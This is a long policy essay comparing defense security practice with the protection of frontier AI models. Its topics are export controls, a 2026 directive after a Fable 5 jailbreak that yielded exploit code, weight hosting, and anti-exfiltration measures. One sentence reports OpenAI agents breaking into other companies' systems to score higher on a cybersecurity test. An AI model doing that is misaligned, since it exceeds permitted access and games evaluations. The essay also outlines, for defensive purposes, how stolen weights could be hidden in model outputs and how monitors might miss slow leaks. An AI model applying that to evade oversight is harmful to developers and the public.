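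Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these rules already apply to what a model writes. The definitions depend on what the information is for, so a missile guidance schematic counts whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four leading US developers, with help from an expert who used to analyze ITAR coverage for the State Department. Every model answered plain questions, without any jailbreak, with information that ITAR would probably cover in at least one weapons category.

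Nobody built anything to check whether the answers in the test were correct, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because the institute kept the categories secret to avoid guiding misuse. Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public, which must cover much of the information in models. But a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published, and giving that design to one person doesn't make it public.

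A defense contractor handles such information one document and one recipient at a time. Someone decides once whether a drawing is controlled and marks it accordingly. Before sharing the drawing, the company checks the recipient's nationality and location, because a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no license, while the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be illegal.

The contractor's method fails for a public model because the model writes a new text for every request, for a reader whose nationality it can't check, and an expert may need hours to classify a single technical answer. The developer could refuse all questions in the controlled fields, but these include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, so the model would lose much of its value to honest engineers. The developer is also probably the legal exporter, and civil penalties can apply even if a user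 tricked the model. The article proposes that the government concentrate on the most dangerous subjects and not demand perfect compliance, which seems to be the only version of the rules a developer could follow.

The contractor's method still works inside an AI company, because the developer knows its employees' nationalities and can log their prompts to unreleased models. Contractors and universities already write technology control plans for this purpose, which set out who may see what and how the organization tracks access.

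### The June 2026 export directive

The best reply to the objection about public access is that a developer can withdraw it. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can correct the safeguards for every user at once or switch the model off, but it can do neither to a stolen copy. Khawam (2026) makes the same point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* about developers who publish a model's weights and then lose control of it. After a developer withdraws access, a distiller still has the answers it collected and a hacker still knows the flaws they found, but neither can get more from the model. In June 2026 the US government made a developer withdraw access.

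On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

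On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all users but kept its older models available.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor.

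Anthropic later tested the claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could already get from a Chinese company. The government may have feared that the method would lead to something worse, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it did.

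The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government faster warnings about serious jailbreaks and earlier access to new models. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

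Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. It had a short list of known users, whom the government could approve much as it approves the buyers of a weapon, while nobody could draw up such a list for Fable 5.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Developers can estimate a user's location from their internet address, which is how regional bans work. But the order depended on citizenship and residence status, so it covered a French engineer visiting Boston but not an American in Paris.

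Defense contractors apply rules like this by checking each new employee's citizenship documents once, before that person sees anything controlled. Even the largest contractors have at most a few hundred thousand employees, while an AI developer may have hundreds of millions of users. With enough time, the developer could also ask its users for passports. At $2 a check, 300 million checks would cost $600 million, under 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the October rate, but the company would probably lose far more revenue from users who refused.

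Checking passports still wouldn't solve the problem of indirect use. Many people reach a model through another company's product, which forwards their requests automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for the two models in internal tools, sales software and automated agents, and to find out which foreign employees or contractors could reach them. If a bank in Ohio built Fable 5 into its help desk and employed programmers in India, Anthropic would see one American customer, and only the bank would know who was using the model.

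A rule based on nationality could therefore work for a large developer only if its business customers did much of the checking. Defense contractors similarly pass their security duties down to suppliers. But those suppliers know in advance that they are handling defense information, while most companies that use an AI model have never dealt with export controls.

### Whether access is an export

The order rested on the idea of a deemed export. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. A company may need the same license to show controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas as to send them to China.

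For this to cover Fable 5, the model had to be controlled technology, and letting someone use it had to count as a release. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the things the government might have meant to control. The weights fit the rules best, but users never receive them, so a control on weights would apply only to the foreign employees who work with them. Some outputs might count as controlled technology, for the reasons given above. The order restricted access to the running model, which is the hardest to fit into the rules.

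Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and a reply as a release. Under a 2016 rule, merely being able to access a technology doesn't count as a release if nothing reveals how it works. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

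The Commerce Department's own record also weakens its position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the act, which would give the department power over remote access. The need for such a bill suggests that the department does not already have that power.

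The risk of distillation would justify limits on volume and fraud better than a ban by nationality. The department could answer that distillation makes access a kind of release, because someone abroad who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model with similar abilities. That reasonably describes 16 million exchanges through fake accounts, but not a Canadian lawyer asking for a contract summary.

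The order's reach was more unusual than its form. Commerce has often sent chip companies private letters saying that a particular sale needs a license. These letters normally concern specific buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from such users had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreigner in the world.

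Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court could settle the question. In November the department issued an interim rule limiting remote access from certain countries to advanced AI chips and servers, according to *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (Political Wire, 2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes the rule's target as China's use of computing power, whereas the June order concerned a finished model.

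### Reactions to the order

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives an export lawyer's case for the order. Export controls have long covered software and know-how, and an AI model with strong hacking abilities is the kind of thing they are meant to restrict. If officials believed that a jailbreak had given foreigners access to those abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. This reasoning makes sense in a short emergency, because a cyberattack can't be undone. It is less persuasive for a suspension that lasted nearly three weeks while other models with the same reported ability stayed on sale.

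Critics objected most to the lack of a process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because it came after release and followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to restore access, citing foreign competition and the need to fix vulnerable networks. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear standards. Rozenshtein, who found the legal basis at least plausible, also thought Congress would have to write such a law.

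Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, worried more about customers abroad. They argued that the order showed foreign governments and businesses that they could lose access to American AI overnight, and that many would turn to Chinese models they can download and keep. RUSI expected a similar push for home-grown models in Europe and Britain.

Some of Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite the Chinese company Z.ai, which released a new model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Training a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have changed only the timing and advertising of the release. They also write that a ban on foreigners shuts out most engineers at the leading developers, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff are foreign-born. But many of them must be citizens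 or permanent residents by now, and the order didn't apply to those groups.

The broader worry about trust is still reasonable. Foreign hospitals and banks had no say in the dispute between Washington and their supplier, and they still lost access to the model. Anthropic kept growing quickly after access returned, but large organizations can take years to change suppliers.

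## Running models in data centers around the world

Customers never receive a model's weights, but the companies that host the model often have a copy in their buildings. A popular model exists in many complete copies, some on machines the developer doesn't own and some in other countries. Many defense security practices were designed for a contractor that controls the room where the secret is kept.

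### Why each site needs a full copy

A model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips pass data through the model's layers, multiplying it by each layer's weights. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, but the next token may use a different part, so the whole model has to stay in the chips' fast memory.

Distant data centers can't easily share one copy of a model. They would have to exchange data for every token, and a signal takes roughly 70 milliseconds to cross the United States and back. At one round trip per token, a 1,000-token answer would take over a minute longer. Developers therefore put at least one full copy at every site that serves the model.

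Most sites need far more than one copy of a model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. An Nvidia B200, a common AI chip, has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory. Six of them could hold the weights, and a standard server with eight would leave some room for users' conversations. A site with 100,000 of these chips could run 12,500 copies.

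For security, the number of sites matters more than the number of copies, because copies in one building share the same guards and network. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. With 20 independent sites, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent, and a single theft gives the thief the complete weights. Real sites aren't fully independent, since they often run the same software and a single flaw could expose them all.

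Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the way to a data center, but the chips need the unencrypted values to run the model (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025). Ways to compute on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical for large AI models.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The machines used for research also hold model weights, but they don't have to accept requests from the public.

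### Who hosts Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on many other companies for computing power. The Korean news site iNews24 lists the largest contracts in Anthropic's stock market filing (정, 2026, *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"*). In August 2026, Anthropic also signed with Volta, a cloud company that had launched about a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone until January 2025, then signed with several of Microsoft's rivals. The OpenAI figures below date from 2025.

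| Developer | Host | Size of the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $269.4 billion over ten years |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
| Anthropic | Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion |
| Anthropic | Volta | $10 billion over six years |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion over five years |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion |
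| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion |

The sums indicate how much the developers depend on outside hosts but not how many copies of the models each host stores, because a rented site may train models, serve them or do both. Anthropic also leases chips from Broadcom for $161 billion over five years. From 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their contract with 90 days' notice, which could leave Anthropic little time to move its models and make sure nothing remains on the old machines.

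Cloud companies also sell developers' models directly to customers. Amazon does this through Bedrock, its service for models from many developers. It runs each developer's models in a separate account that the developer can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but it also means the developer must rely on Amazon to protect the weights. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models from its own cloud in much the same way.

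Outside hosting isn't necessarily less secure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have protected other companies' data for many years and probably have more security staff than any AI developer. A week-old company has no such record, though Anthropic may have vetted the company carefully. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic rushing to find capacity after unexpected demand for its programming and office tools, and rushing makes careful vetting harder.

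A defense prime, by contrast, can't give classified work to a supplier until the supplier has its own facility clearance, and DCSA took 18 months to vet Anthropic for one. The government or the developers could adapt this practice by approving each host before it receives any weights. The check wouldn't depend on who the final customers are, but it would have to take much less than 18 months to keep up with the industry.

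Someone also has to decide which company is responsible for what. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, divides responsibility among the data center's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, but puts more emphasis on the operator.

Thieves can easily find the data centers. *How AI is powered* (2026), Better Data Center Project's study of Anthropic's electricity use and carbon emissions, comes with a public online map of the company's computing commitments.

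### Copies in other countries

Amazon has offered Claude from data centers in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Sydney, among other places, and Microsoft has offered OpenAI's models from Sweden and Japan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a very large site in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build.

Data protection is one reason to host models abroad, since many hospitals, banks and governments want their data to stay in their own country or region. The United States may also run short of electricity and sites for data centers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* starts from those domestic limits before turning to the security risks. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies should build AI infrastructure together and have only a short time to pull ahead. Speed is a weak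 reason for hosting abroad. Sending a request from Paris to Virginia adds about a tenth of a second to an answer that may take several seconds, because the delay comes once per request rather than once per token.

The main added risk is that a foreign government has power over the building. Its police can enter with or without a court order, and its intelligence service can pressure local staff. That risk is smaller in Sweden than in many other places, but the United States has found even close allies spying on it.

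Under the NISP, a contractor may store classified information abroad only at a place under US government control, such as an embassy or a military base. Ordinary commercial data centers would not qualify, so a developer bound by this rule would have to stop hosting its models abroad.

A looser rule might forbid the export of only the most capable models. The Biden administration issued a similar rule in January 2025 that would have required a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A developer could do something similar voluntarily by serving its newest model to foreigners from American sites and hosting only older ones abroad, but it would lose some customers whose data can't leave their country.

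*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and suggests keeping a model's weights only at the data center that trained it and perhaps a few others. The paper's aim is to let countries check each other's use of AI, but storing the weights at fewer sites would also make theft harder.

### How weapons makers protect what leaves the factory

Defense contractors lose control of their products too. Allies buy American jets and station them at their own bases, and some missiles land without exploding. In April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. Its crew did not destroy all the secret equipment and data on board. China returned the plane in pieces three months later.

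The Pentagon addresses this with anti-tamper engineering, which means designing a weapon so that someone who gets hold of it can't easily learn how it works or alter it. Engineers first decide which parts would hurt the United States most if an adversary understood them, then judge how likely an adversary is to obtain the weapon and choose protections to match. They may encrypt the software, seal the chips in a coating that is hard to remove without damage, or add sensors that erase the encryption keys when someone opens the case. Foreign buyers sometimes get a version without the most sensitive parts, and Congress has banned all exports of the F-22 fighter since the late 1990s.

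Anti-tamper engineering is the closest defense practice to what a hosted model needs, because it assumes that the adversary may already have the machine. But it often aims only to delay the adversary. A country that captures a missile has to work out the design, build a factory and find the materials, and the missile may be out of date by the time it finishes several years later. A thief who extracts a model's weights doesn't need a factory and can run the model within days on rented or existing chips, so a single failure defeats the protection entirely.

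The developer has some advantages over a missile maker, though. Its chips sit in a guarded building, where staff can notice someone opening a server. The developer can refuse to send the decryption key to a machine that looks suspicious. It can also tolerate false alarms, because it can reload an erased model from another copy, while a missile that erases itself by mistake is useless in battle.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well anti-tamper protections work, because the details are secret. In 2004 Congress's auditors found that managers of weapons programs had trouble deciding which technologies were critical, and that protections cost more when engineers added them late. Timing matters for AI chips too. In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn developers to involve chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, because security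 features take years to develop.

The draft calls for protection wherever a chip handles unencrypted data, including the cores that do the calculations. It also calls for chipmakers to guard their design and manufacturing, since someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every later defense. Buyers would then test the chips and inspect them with methods such as X-rays.

### A limit on outgoing data

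Seals and sensors stop thieves who have physical access to the machine, but many thieves would come in over a network. Limiting how much data leaves the site is a simple defense against them, because model weights are so large.

At an internal site where only the developer's staff use the same 1-terabyte model, a limit of 10 gigabytes of outgoing data a day is plenty for the text and research results they need. A thief using the entire allowance would need 100 days to send out the whole model, which gives the developer time to notice that something is wrong. The developer can enforce the limit in hardware, for example with a connection that can't carry data any faster, so that even a hacker who controls every computer inside can't raise it.

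Suppose the same model runs at a public site that produces 500 billion tokens a day. At about 4 bytes per token, the site legitimately sends out 2 terabytes of text daily, twice the size of the model. Any limit on outgoing data would have to be at least that high to avoid cutting off paying customers, but it would then allow enough data out to copy the model in half a day. A thief who used only 1 percent of the traffic could send 20 gigabytes a day and finish in 50 days, half the time needed at the internal site.

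Thiergart and colleagues also propose a hardware limit for isolated enclaves inside an air-gapped network. They say it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, which is not the case at the public site.

Dividing the public site into smaller units would help somewhat. If 500 groups of chips share the work equally, each needs to send only 4 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controls one group would need 250 days to steal the model. But a thief who compromises software that all the groups run could take a different piece of the model from each.

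The example makes theft look too easy in one respect, because the thief would have to hide the weights in normal-looking answers and collect them through customer accounts. Ordinary text leaves little room for hidden data. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) find in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief may be able to compress weights by 16 to 100 times, so a limit would delay theft less than the original file size implies. The example also ignores backups, maintenance connections and stolen drives, which a thief could use to take the weights without sending them through customer traffic.

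### Checking the answers

A defense contractor may have a person review a file before it leaves a classified network. The public site handles 500 billion tokens a day, or roughly 375 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours covers 120,000 words, so reviewing all of the site's text this way would take about 3 million people.

Software can also make model weights harder to steal. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose rerunning requests on a trusted machine with the same random choices and comparing the answers. The two answers should be nearly the same unless the server changed some of the words, which it would have to do to hide data in them. In their example, this check increased the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

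The method can miss a patient thief, because honest servers also differ slightly from run to run and the thief can hide within those differences. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) therefore combine weak evidence from many answers. On all four models they tested, their monitor quickly caught a thief who didn't know the server's random choices. It missed some very slow leaks by a thief who did know them. They conclude that such leaks may be too slow for stealing whole models but could still carry small secrets, such as a customer's prompt or an algorithmic insight.

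Both teams tested open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. A slow leak threatens model weights less than most military secrets, because a model that takes a year to steal will be well behind the newest ones by the time the thief has it.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to solve the problem of the outside host. It uses hardware that keeps data and model weights encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while they are in use. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, a developer could use it roughly as follows:

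1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host.
2. The host starts an approved program in a protected area of the machine, which the host's own operating system can't read.
3. The hardware measures the program and signs a statement of what is running, a step called attestation.
4. A key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the program is the approved one.
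5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and answers requests.

AI chips make model weights harder to protect, because the weights have to travel from the main processor to several other chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation can encrypt those connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that protects the weights in the processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the links between them.

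Confidential computing is meant to protect a model's weights from the people who run the data center. A developer could in principle use someone else's data center, even a foreign one, without trusting its staff. No common defense practice does quite the same thing. A cleared contractor protects a computer by controlling who enters the room.

In practice, an AI company has to trust the hosts that run its models not to attack the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's confidential computing system, lists sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its internal connections, among the threats that the system doesn't cover. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing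 under $1,000. They extracted keys that sign attestation statements and showed that a host could use the keys to fake Nvidia's protections as well. The attack requires access to the server, which a host's employee has.

Thiergart and colleagues point to a related weakness in Blackwell. Its memory isolation depends on the security of the main processor, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protections can get around the AI chip's as well. They want AI chips whose protections don't depend on the rest of the machine.

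The keys that decrypt the weights are another weak point. Many companies would find it easiest to keep them in the cloud company's key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who takes over the developer's administrator account there could change that service's rules and decrypt the weights elsewhere. RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping the keys inside the protected area for SL4 and SL5, but that is difficult to build. The approved program can also have bugs, and an attacker may try to restore an old version with a known flaw.

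Confidential computing also does not reduce the amount of data that leaves in the model's answers. A flawed program inside the protected area could still hide weights in its output, so the developer would also need to limit outgoing data and check the answers.

Even with these gaps, confidential computing would make theft harder for a dishonest cloud administrator or a hacker who gets into the host's systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organizations what mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations. Still, the two rankings fit the evidence on physical attacks, since confidential computing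 is partly available now and the hardware module would fill its largest gap.

Developers also have to worry that hardware may be compromised before it reaches the data center. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage operators from buying components from China.

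### RAND's secure inference data centers

All these measures add security to a data center designed for general use. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed starting from scratch with a building that only runs trained models and is designed to meet SL5.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts. A hacker who breaks into the part that receives requests, for example, should not be able to reach the part that holds the weights. Data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, connect some of the parts. One common type is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software flaw can make it send data backwards.

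A data center that runs a model for users still needs one path for incoming requests and another for outgoing responses. An attacker could try to send in a malicious request and get data out hidden in the response. Data diodes don't remove that danger, but they force all traffic through a few known points where simple devices can check it.

RAND wants those devices, and the rules by which the parts exchange data, to be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a component follows its specification for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tries. A proof can't help if the specification is wrong or if someone has tampered with the hardware. Smaller components are also easier to verify, which is one reason RAND leaves out every feature the center doesn't need.

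Comer and Young (2026), one of them a RAND researcher, had made similar choices a few months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They describe a center with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight restrictions on what anyone may bring in. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

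RAND says that proven technologies are enough to build such a center today, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for many uses. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency could use such a center to analyze a large set of reports overnight, but it would not work for a programmer who wants an AI agent to search the web, run code and answer within seconds.

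RAND also recommends that interested organizations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the center was still a plan in August. A system built from proven parts can still be insecure, because attackers often get in through the connections between them.

### Whether a public service can reach SL5

People who work on SL5 have doubted that a company could meet it and still serve customers. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 or everything would have to close. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published the next year describes systems with no publicly accessible parts. Its main use case is a developer whose models do AI research inside the company, and the authors expect this research to become worth more than selling access to the models.

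If a center can receive requests and return answers at SL5, as in RAND's design, a developer could in principle let paying customers send some of those requests. Some customers might even accept the delays, since OpenAI and Anthropic already sell batch processing at about half price to those who can wait up to 24 hours, for jobs such as sorting documents. A small batch service with strict limits on the length of answers would be much more like the internal site in the example than the public one.

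However, it would look very little like ChatGPT or Claude. Those services answer within seconds, use online tools and run in many buildings that belong to other companies. Their software changes constantly, the chips have known gaps in protection against physical attack, and normal traffic is large enough to hide a leak. SL5 requires only that a developer can plausibly claim to stop most top-priority state operations, but a developer couldn't claim that for such a service today. A model that needs SL5 now would therefore have to be kept off these services.

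## Frequent releases and security approval

RAND's design for an SL5 data center depends on fixed software, but a public AI service changes constantly. A defense authorization usually covers only one configuration, so after a large enough change someone has to decide again whether the system is safe to run.

### How defense approval works

A weapons program begins with written requirements, such as a missile's range and the attacks its computers must withstand. The contractor builds to those requirements, and the government tests the result. The computers also need a security authorization, which usually takes five steps:

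1. The program's staff describe the system, including its machines, software, connections and the information it holds.
2. They estimate how much harm a breach could do and choose protections to match.
3. An assessor checks that the protections are in place and work.
4. A senior official weighs the remaining risk and either refuses or signs an authorization to operate, often for up to three years.
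5. The staff monitor the system and report changes to it.

After that, changes go through configuration control. An engineer proposes a change, a board judges how it would affect security, and the staff record what they did. Swapping a broken disk for an identical one may need only an entry in the record, but a new operating system or a connection to another network may need a new security assessment before anyone can use it.

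The record also helps reveal tampering, since an attacker who alters the system makes it differ from the record. But the method depends on changes being fairly rare. A month-long review is tolerable for a radar computer that gets new software once a year. If a service changes daily, the reviewers will always be examining a version the company has already replaced.

### Release schedules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programs and puts the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years, up from the year before. GAO expects the average to keep rising because some programs have delayed important milestones without changing their delivery dates.

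Anthropic announced or made all of these changes in less than five months of 2026:

| Date | Event | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 released | Model |
| February 17 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 released | Model |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview released to selected organizations | Model |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released | Model and safeguards |
| June 12 | Both June models withdrawn after the export directive | Access |
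| June 26 | Mythos 5 cleared for trusted partners | Access |
| July 1 | Fable 5 restored with a new classifier | Safeguards |

The list leaves out other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and the small software changes that companies make without announcing them.

The two timescales aren't directly comparable, because the 12 years include inventing technology and testing prototypes, and security approval takes up only a small part of that time. A new version of Claude is also more like an upgrade to an aircraft in service than a new aircraft. Still, a developer that made one notable change a month would make 144 in 12 years.

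### What an approval can cover

Approving an AI service could mean approving the model, the software that serves it, or the site (the buildings, networks and staff around it). Frequent releases complicate approval of the model or the software much more than approval of the site.

An engineer who changes an aircraft's landing gear can usually say which other parts need retesting. Training a new AI model, however, changes a huge number of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave, so the developer has to repeat most of its tests, including those the previous model passed. These tests still cover only a small sample of what users might ask. The government acted on a jailbreak of Fable 5 three days after the model's release.

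The serving software loads the weights, routes requests and applies safeguards. It probably changes more often than the model, but engineers can see which lines of code changed, test the changes automatically and restore the old version if something breaks. Frequent releases make it impractical for a person to review every change, but automatic checks are still possible.

A new AI model may be just another large file on the same servers. The guards, cameras and vetted administrators protect it as they did the previous one. Because these protections don't depend on the version, a site's security approval could remain valid through many releases.

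A defense contractor with a Secret facility clearance can receive new Secret documents every day without a new clearance, but it can't accept Top Secret ones. The government could similarly approve an AI site for models up to some level of capability.

The limit would be necessary because a site that is secure enough for a weaker model may not be secure enough for a more capable one. A foreign state may try much harder to steal the more capable model, and the model itself might attack the site from inside. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

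NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centers describes the computing part of a site without tying it to any particular model. It divides the equipment into four zones:

- The computing zone trains and runs models.
- The storage zone holds data.
- The access zone receives requests from outside.
- The management zone lets administrators control and monitor the rest.

A developer can load a new model into the computing zone without moving the boundaries between zones. But the draft leaves the buildings, outer perimeter, supply chain and staff to a related project, so it omits much of what changes most slowly. It is also a threat analysis with basic recommendations, so an inspector could not yet use it as a checklist.

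The equipment also changes often. NIST notes that hardware in these centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a workable approval would have to let staff replace parts with identical, checked ones. NIST also contrasts audits, which capture a single moment, with the frequent updates of AI models, and calls for automatic logging wherever data is handled. Accounts that can read the weights need checking more than once a year, though an annual inspection may be enough for a fence.

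### Approving the process instead of the version

The Pentagon created continuous authorization for its own software teams that want to release often. An official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release new versions without seeking approval for each one. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that writes software for planning air operations, received one of the first such approvals in 2018.

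In 2022 the Pentagon set three main conditions: the team must monitor its protections continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and use an approved process that secures the software from the first line of code to its release. In practice, each new version passes through automatic tests and scans for known flaws. A version that fails isn't released, and the official can withdraw the authorization if the team stops meeting the conditions.

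If a developer makes 50 software changes a week and each one takes a reviewer ten working days, the developer would need 100 full-time reviewers. If automatic checks can clear 49 of the 50, it would need only two. But the checks could approve a harmful change that looks routine, so the developer has to guard the checking system at least as carefully as the product.

Civilian agencies are trying something similar with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for government use. A company traditionally had to write long descriptions of its protections, hire an outside assessor and get permission before making major changes. In March 2025 the program announced an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written description with evidence that software can check automatically. The program has also begun letting companies make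 many significant changes by notifying agencies instead of waiting for approval.

These reforms suit the software that serves a model better than the model itself. A scan for a known flaw has a clear result, but a model can pass every test and still have a dangerous ability that no tester thought to look for. A developer could get its testing process approved, with outside testers and fixed limits on what a model may do, but it would also need a way to withdraw the model quickly. FedRAMP is also limited because it mainly protects the government's data. A cloud service could pass even if the developer guards the original weights poorly on a research network that the assessor never examined.

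### Defense procurement is speeding up too

The contrast with defense may shrink because the Pentagon is trying to buy weapons faster. President Trump ordered a reform of defense purchasing in April 2025, and the Pentagon adopted a new acquisition strategy that November. It is also making more use of the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that should take a program no more than five years. It plans to spend at least $49 billion through this route on 23 of its most expensive programs.

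So far the faster route has often disappointed. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Some programs ended without producing anything the military could use. In a separate June 2026 report, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies still don't make repeated small improvements a basic principle for all weapons programs, as leading commercial companies do.

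Five years is still a very long time in AI, so the industries remain different even with these reforms. But the reforms weaken the case for copying the traditional process, because the Pentagon is trying to replace it.

### Government access before release

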